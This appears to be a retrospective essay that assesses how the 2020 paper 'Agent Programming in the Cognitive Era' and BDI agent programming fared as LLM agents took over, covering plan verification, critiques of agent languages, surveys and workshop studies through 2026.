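Many hospital tasks have a standard procedure that staff must follow for safety or legal reasons, so a hospital wouldn't want a robot to improvise everything. Bordini and colleagues think BDI programs suit such settings because they are already divided into goals and plans. A developer can fix how the agent pursues some goals and let it adapt how it pursues others, which the paper calls controlled adaptation.

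The paper uses the planning researcher Hector Geffner's distinction between three ways of producing an agent's behaviour. A programmer can write it, but must anticipate every contingency, and the result is often brittle. The agent can learn it from experience, which is more flexible but takes a lot of computation and tends to work only for a limited range of tasks. Or a planner can derive it from a model of the actions, sensors and goals, if somebody supplies the model and the planner can solve it in time.

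The delivery robot could use all three. The hospital might insist on a handwritten plan for handing over medicine, with a check that the right nurse is receiving it. A planner could work out the route from a map of the building. The robot could learn from experience whether the lift or the ramp is usually quicker at a given hour. One goal can have plans from several sources, with context conditions that determine when each applies. "Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era" says that agent platforms would need new tools to support this, such as simulators in which agents can train.

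Planning during operation is also more practical than it was when Georgeff and Lansky designed PRS. Logan reports that by 2012 the best classical planners could solve over half the problems from an international competition in less than a tenth of a second.

It is harder to tell whether a generated plan is as trustworthy as a handwritten one. The model-based approach can provide a conditional guarantee. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) presents a tool that produces AgentSpeak plans before the agent starts. The developer supplies a model of the environment and writes the goal in ATL, a logic that describes what a group of agents can bring about. A model checker then looks for a strategy that achieves the goal, for each combination of things the agent might know or not know.

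For a game in which two agents must meet at a treasure on a small grid, the tool generated 11,025 plans for one agent in just under five minutes. Léveillé expects the plans to work as intended if the model is correct and every combination of actions has only one possible outcome, but in a hospital corridor the same combination can have several.

An LLM doesn't need such a model, but its plans don't have even a conditional guarantee. Suppose it writes a third delivery plan for the robot to use when the ramp is blocked, and the plan takes the lift without checking whether the lift works. The two handwritten plans are as safe as before, but the robot can now set off for a lift it believes is broken. The earlier proof covered a library of two plans, so the developer has to repeat it for three.

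That's feasible here. If the new plan has four steps, the model checker searches at most 104 combinations instead of 72. Each yes/no belief the LLM adds doubles the number.

Repeating the proof may still not be enough. In the format that Ciatto and colleagues use, a plan can add and remove beliefs as well as act. A generated plan could therefore add the belief `lift_working` while the lift is out of order. The handwritten lift plan would become applicable, and the robot would drive to a broken lift. This wouldn't violate the property that the developer had proved, because the robot would believe that the lift worked. So keeping the plans for a critical goal fixed isn't sufficient if generated plans for other goals can change the beliefs that the fixed plans depend on.

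A developer could forbid generated plans to touch those beliefs, but none of the four constraints does so. Ciatto and colleagues leave validating and verifying generated plans to future work, and Agiollo and Omicini describe symbolic verification of plans as underdeveloped across the field.

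## How the field responded as language models took over

Bordini and colleagues published their paper two and a half years before ChatGPT appeared. By late 2026, an "AI agent" usually means an LLM that pursues a user's goal by calling software tools, and few such systems contain a BDI interpreter.

The paper seems to have attracted citations and follow-up work but no real debate. Some of the citations are minor. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) lists it among its references. Agiollo and Omicini cite it for the strengths of BDI agents, but their survey is about other questions. Most of the people who took the ideas further belong to the authors' own community, and one of them, Ricci, co-wrote the paper. The lack of debate is therefore weak evidence that the argument is right, since researchers who train agents may never have read it.

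### Why few people used agent languages

The bluntest criticism of the field, *Agents are Dead. Long live Agents!* (Dignum and Dignum, 2020), came out in the same week as "Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era" but was not a reply to it. Looking back on more than 25 years in agent research, Dignum and Dignum wrote that agents had failed to deliver in e-commerce, web services, serious games and social simulation, and that very few real applications existed.

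They blamed the platforms for part of this. Anyone could download a deep learning package and start solving problems, but nobody outside the agent community had an agent platform they could readily use. Agent programs for real problems also became convoluted, because much of what an agent does is easier to write as an ordinary procedure. They thought the BDI model worked well only for very specific types of problem.

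They also thought that agent researchers had left out essential features of the problems they wanted to solve. Video games, for example, looked like an ideal application because goals would make a character behave consistently over time. But the standard platforms didn't support controlling a character's body, and nobody had worked out how the agent's tactical reasoning should relate to its movements.

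This criticism goes further than the one in the 2020 paper. Bordini and colleagues wanted to keep the BDI structure and add the missing reasoning, whereas Dignum and Dignum wanted a new architecture that starts from the social situation. Their agent would follow custom in situations it recognises and deliberate about its goals and values only when the situation is unclear. They sketched this design but reported no tests.

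*Agents and Robots for Reliable Engineered Autonomy*, by the organisers of a 2020 workshop, mentions that developers gain no significant advantage by switching to an agent language, because they can write most applications in more contemporary languages.

The main evidence that BDI platforms speed up development is a 2006 business case that Bordini and colleagues cite, which reported an average productivity gain of 350%. In *30 Years of Engineering Multi-Agent Systems*, slides for a November 2025 talk, Winikoff (2025) calls such figures unverified and points out that the people who reported them worked for a company selling agent technology. In Logan's figures, no more than a tenth of mature agent applications used a BDI platform. That share would surely be higher if the gain were anywhere near 350%.

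The objection about bodies has since weakened. The EMAS *Programme* for the May 2026 workshop includes a study by Nazzaro, Gatti and Ferrando in which unmodified Jason agents drive in simulated Formula One races. The simulator handles the car's dynamics and last-resort collision avoidance, while the agents decide when to brake, overtake or defend their position. This division is sensible, but the study came well after game developers had found other tools.

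### Eliminativism and the cognitive hourglass

LLMs gave developers a reason to skip both agent languages and the concepts behind them. In *The Cognitive Hourglass*, Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024) call this attitude *eliminativism*, the belief that understanding a system's lower-level mechanisms makes higher-level concepts unnecessary. They contrast it with reductionism, which explains the higher level by the lower one but keeps both. For example, chemists can explain chemical bonds through physics and still use the laws of bonding.

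People who build and use agents think about goals, plans and beliefs, but they control an LLM agent with prompts and examples. Ricci and colleagues argue that this gap makes it harder to build a system out of simpler parts and to understand what it does. The problem grows when several agents work together, because each has to predict what the others will do.

The remedy takes its shape from the internet. Many kinds of network lie at the bottom, many applications lie at the top, and the Internet Protocol connects them through a narrow middle layer, so an application works the same way whatever network carries its data. In the cognitive hourglass, the bottom holds LLMs and other agent technologies, and the top holds people and the applications they build. Five kinds of content pass through the neck, illustrated here with the delivery robot:

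- *wishes*, or goals, such as having the medicine on the ward
- *hows*, or plans, such as taking the ramp
- *constraints*, such as never using a lift that is out of order
- *whys*, or explanations, such as the reason for avoiding the lift
- *whats*, or beliefs, such as the ramp being clear

Ricci's position had changed since the 2020 paper, in which developers would fit other kinds of AI into a BDI agent. In the hourglass, Jason is at the bottom beside the LLMs, as one technology among several, and the concepts in the neck do not require any particular way of building the agent. This position is easier to defend because nobody has to adopt an agent language.

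It also gives up the assurance that an agent's stated reasons are the ones it acted on. When a Jason robot reports that it took the ramp because it believed the lift was broken, its interpreter did test that belief. An LLM can produce the same sentence whether or not the broken lift affected its choice. Ricci and colleagues suggest causal models as one form of explanation, so they want more than plausible text. But they leave open which concepts belong in the neck and how to connect it to the technologies below.

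The comparison with chemistry also assumes that beliefs and goals predict an LLM's behavior well. Chemists keep the laws of bonding because these laws predict well. Beliefs and goals predict what a BDI agent will do because its interpreter runs on them, but how well they predict what an LLM will do is an empirical question, and *The Cognitive Hourglass* contains no experiment on it.

Developers have also largely kept the vocabulary of agent programming. In *Engineering the Next Generation of Multi-Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Bairy and colleagues cite Google's definition of an AI agent, which mentions goals, reasoning, planning and memory. But most LLM agents lack the explicit data structures that gave such words an exact meaning in a BDI program.

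### Which parts of the agent received learning

Agiollo and Omicini share the worry about eliminativism. In their October 2025 survey, they tried to counter it by sorting existing systems by the BDI component that machine learning served. They ran four queries on five bibliographic search engines, looked through the first five pages of results each time, and followed up the surveys they found.

Of the 98 papers, 81 dealt with planning, belief representation, or both. Only seven addressed belief revision, in which an agent resolves conflicts between new information and what it already believes, and most of those just turned sensor output into beliefs. The survey's table on sensing has only eight entries.

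Agiollo and Omicini attribute the imbalance partly to the popularity of LLMs, which can store beliefs as text and write plans from them. They also suggest that components such as belief revision need outputs that people can check, which is difficult with black-box models. That may well explain what researchers chose to work on, but generated plans need checking too, because a bad one can undermine the rest of the program, as in the earlier example of a plan that adds a false belief about the lift.

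Only 38 of the 98 papers came with publicly available software. These included 31 of the 50 papers that used LLMs, but only seven of the other 48. Five years after "Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era" called for research on combining BDI agents with machine learning, there was little public software for doing so with older kinds of machine learning.

The survey is a poor measure of how popular BDI agents are. Agiollo and Omicini included systems whose creators never described them as BDI, if their parts could be matched to BDI components. For example, they included Reflexion, an LLM agent that writes down feedback on its attempts and consults these notes later, and they counted the notes as the agent's beliefs. Under such a broad rule, most LLM agents that have a memory and a goal could probably qualify. Of the survey's 98 papers, 68 appeared after 2020, but this growth may mostly show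 that people were building agents with belief-like and plan-like parts without using the BDI literature.

### Advice to the builders of LLM agents

By 2025 some agent researchers were addressing the makers of LLM agents directly. In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, first posted in November 2025, Dignum and Dignum (2026) argued that LLM agents need the models that agent researchers had developed over decades. They compared current LLM agents with ten concepts from the field. They judged six, including BDI architecture, norms and trust, to be absent, rare or not explicit, and found the other four, such as coordination, only in a weak form.

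Dignum and Dignum's main concern is reliability. Suppose an LLM agent books flights to a conference and picks a return flight after the last session. Next time it might choose a flight on the morning of the last day because that one is on sale. A traditional agent can also meet a case its developer forgot, but it tends to stop and ask the user. Dignum and Dignum consider a wrong action worse than no action in some respects, especially if other agents act on the result before anyone notices and people then have to undo many steps.

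They give a good example of how natural language can cause problems between agents. Someone wants to avoid a visitor and has a personal agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent doesn't have this information, so it asks the visitor and mentions who wanted it. Traditional agent languages would prevent this because they have separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me".

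Dignum and Dignum suggest starting with a traditional agent and letting an LLM handle the practical details of complex actions, while the agent checks the results. This is close to what the 2020 paper called AI as a service. Checking the results may be the hard part. A robot can easily check that it has reached the first floor, but an agent can reject a flight home that leaves before the last session only if its developer thought to test for that.

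*Agentifying Agentic AI* relies on argument and imagined cases, and some of its criticisms soon became outdated. It described LLM agents as fragile on tasks that need sustained reasoning, but by late 2026 the best ones often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Winikoff's criticism of LLM planning has the same problem, because the slides support it with a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1, which several generations of models have since surpassed. The point about reliability holds up better, because an agent that usually succeeds can still fail unexpectedly. Dignum and Dignum accept some of the blame for the lack of contact, admitting that their community had failed to communicate its work.

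The community's priorities had moved some way from those of the 2020 paper. In their 2026 roadmap, Rodriguez and colleagues describe an afternoon at the 2025 EMAS workshop in Detroit when participants wrote down challenges and voted on them. Modelling the environment got eight votes, explainability seven and communication six. Testing and verification received fewer. Participants did not consider specialised topics most urgent, including programming abstractions, which take up most of the 2020 paper.

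These numbers are small and come from a self-selected group. The organisers had also asked everyone to think about a swarm of drones in a disaster, which may have favoured the environment as a topic. Still, participants agreed with Bordini and colleagues on the general direction, and several groups favoured putting learning modules inside well-defined multi-agent frameworks. The participants' most popular idea for explainability, with five votes, was to have agents communicate in text that someone can summarise. Producing a formal justification for every action got four votes, and participants expected it to take much more effort.

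At the 2026 workshop in Paphos, Cyprus, a panel that included Louise Dennis and Michael Winikoff discussed what the "agentic" community could learn from EMAS "or vice versa". The workshop's 39 papers included work on LLM agents, BDI agents and combinations of the two. A couple of the papers tested claims that the 2020 paper had only asserted.

Radeva and Cardoso ran a controlled user study with the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which a person and an AI partner prepare meals together. Their BDI agent collaborated better than state-of-the-art agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, and participants found it more predictable and its intentions easier to read. The earlier studies of explanation had not compared programmed agents with learned ones. The study doesn't establish whether BDI agents have the same advantages over LLM agents, which can at least describe in words what they are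 doing.

The other study is about pumps in a water network. Islam and colleagues started with a trained agent that was good at saving money but could let a tank's water level go outside safe limits. They added a BDI agent to supervise it. In preliminary tests, the combination kept to the limits better than the trained agent alone, at a similar cost. Operators can also change the limits, say for a different season, without retraining anything. This is much like the hybrid Bordini and colleagues imagined, in which programmed behaviour supervises learned behaviour.

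### What trained agents do without a plan library

The success of LLM agents is an argument against the 2020 paper. An agent looking for a fault in a large program reads the code, makes a guess, runs tests and changes its approach, perhaps for hours. Nobody could have written a plan library for this in advance, because the right steps depend on code that the agent's developer has never seen.

A developer could write a very general plan, with sub-goals for finding the fault, fixing it and testing the result, and have an LLM achieve each of them. But the LLM would then carry out nearly all of the task, and the BDI program would add little more than an outline. The approach seems more useful when the situations are limited and the rules are known, as with the water tanks or the handover of medicine. It also suits small devices and tight budgets. Dignum and Dignum estimate that an LLM agent's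 calls cost up to a few hundred dollars a month, compared with almost nothing for a traditional agent.

The opacity that worried Bordini and colleagues remains, and Winikoff lists it first among the weaknesses of LLMs. A BDI program around an LLM could only restrict which actions the LLM was able to take, and wouldn't explain the LLM's choices.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Bordini and colleagues thought that predictions of training replacing programming overstated the likely effect of machine learning, and that agent programming would keep a key role. So far, training has displaced more than they expected. Trained models choose the actions in most systems now sold as AI agents, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Programming persists, since LLM agents run inside ordinary software that gives them tools and permissions, and much of what they produce is code. But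 agent programming languages have no key role in either that software or the code the agents produce.

The paper made a related prediction that proved more accurate, that developers would stop specifying exactly what an agent does and instead supply strategy, advice and norms. People who write instructions for LLM agents now do this every day, but in plain English rather than the new agent languages the authors hoped for.

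The paper also expected AI services to bring quick gains to agent developers. Outside the BDI community the gains were enormous, but the roles were reversed. Bordini and colleagues pictured an agent program that calls a trained model when needed, whereas in a typical LLM agent the model selects which programs to call. Progress on BDI platforms was slower. The ASTRA library now makes it easy to connect an LLM, but as late as 2025 Agiollo and Omicini found no frameworks for connecting advanced machine-learned sensing to Jason and similar platforms, the kind of integration the paper had described as a short-term opportunity.

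"Agent Programming in the Cognitive Era" predicted that embedded AI would bring larger gains than AI services in the medium to long term, so it is too early to judge the prediction. The plan-writing experiment by Ciatto and colleagues and the supervised pumps show that combining agents with AI can work. Neither compares an agent with embedded AI to one that calls the same AI as a service, which a test of the prediction would require.

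The last forecast was that beliefs, goals and intentions would remain a fruitful framework for research for at least twenty years, until 2040, and after six years it is on course. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026), from November, shows that researchers are still working on the design of the languages themselves. But this was the easiest forecast to meet, because a small community can keep finding good questions in a framework that few others use.
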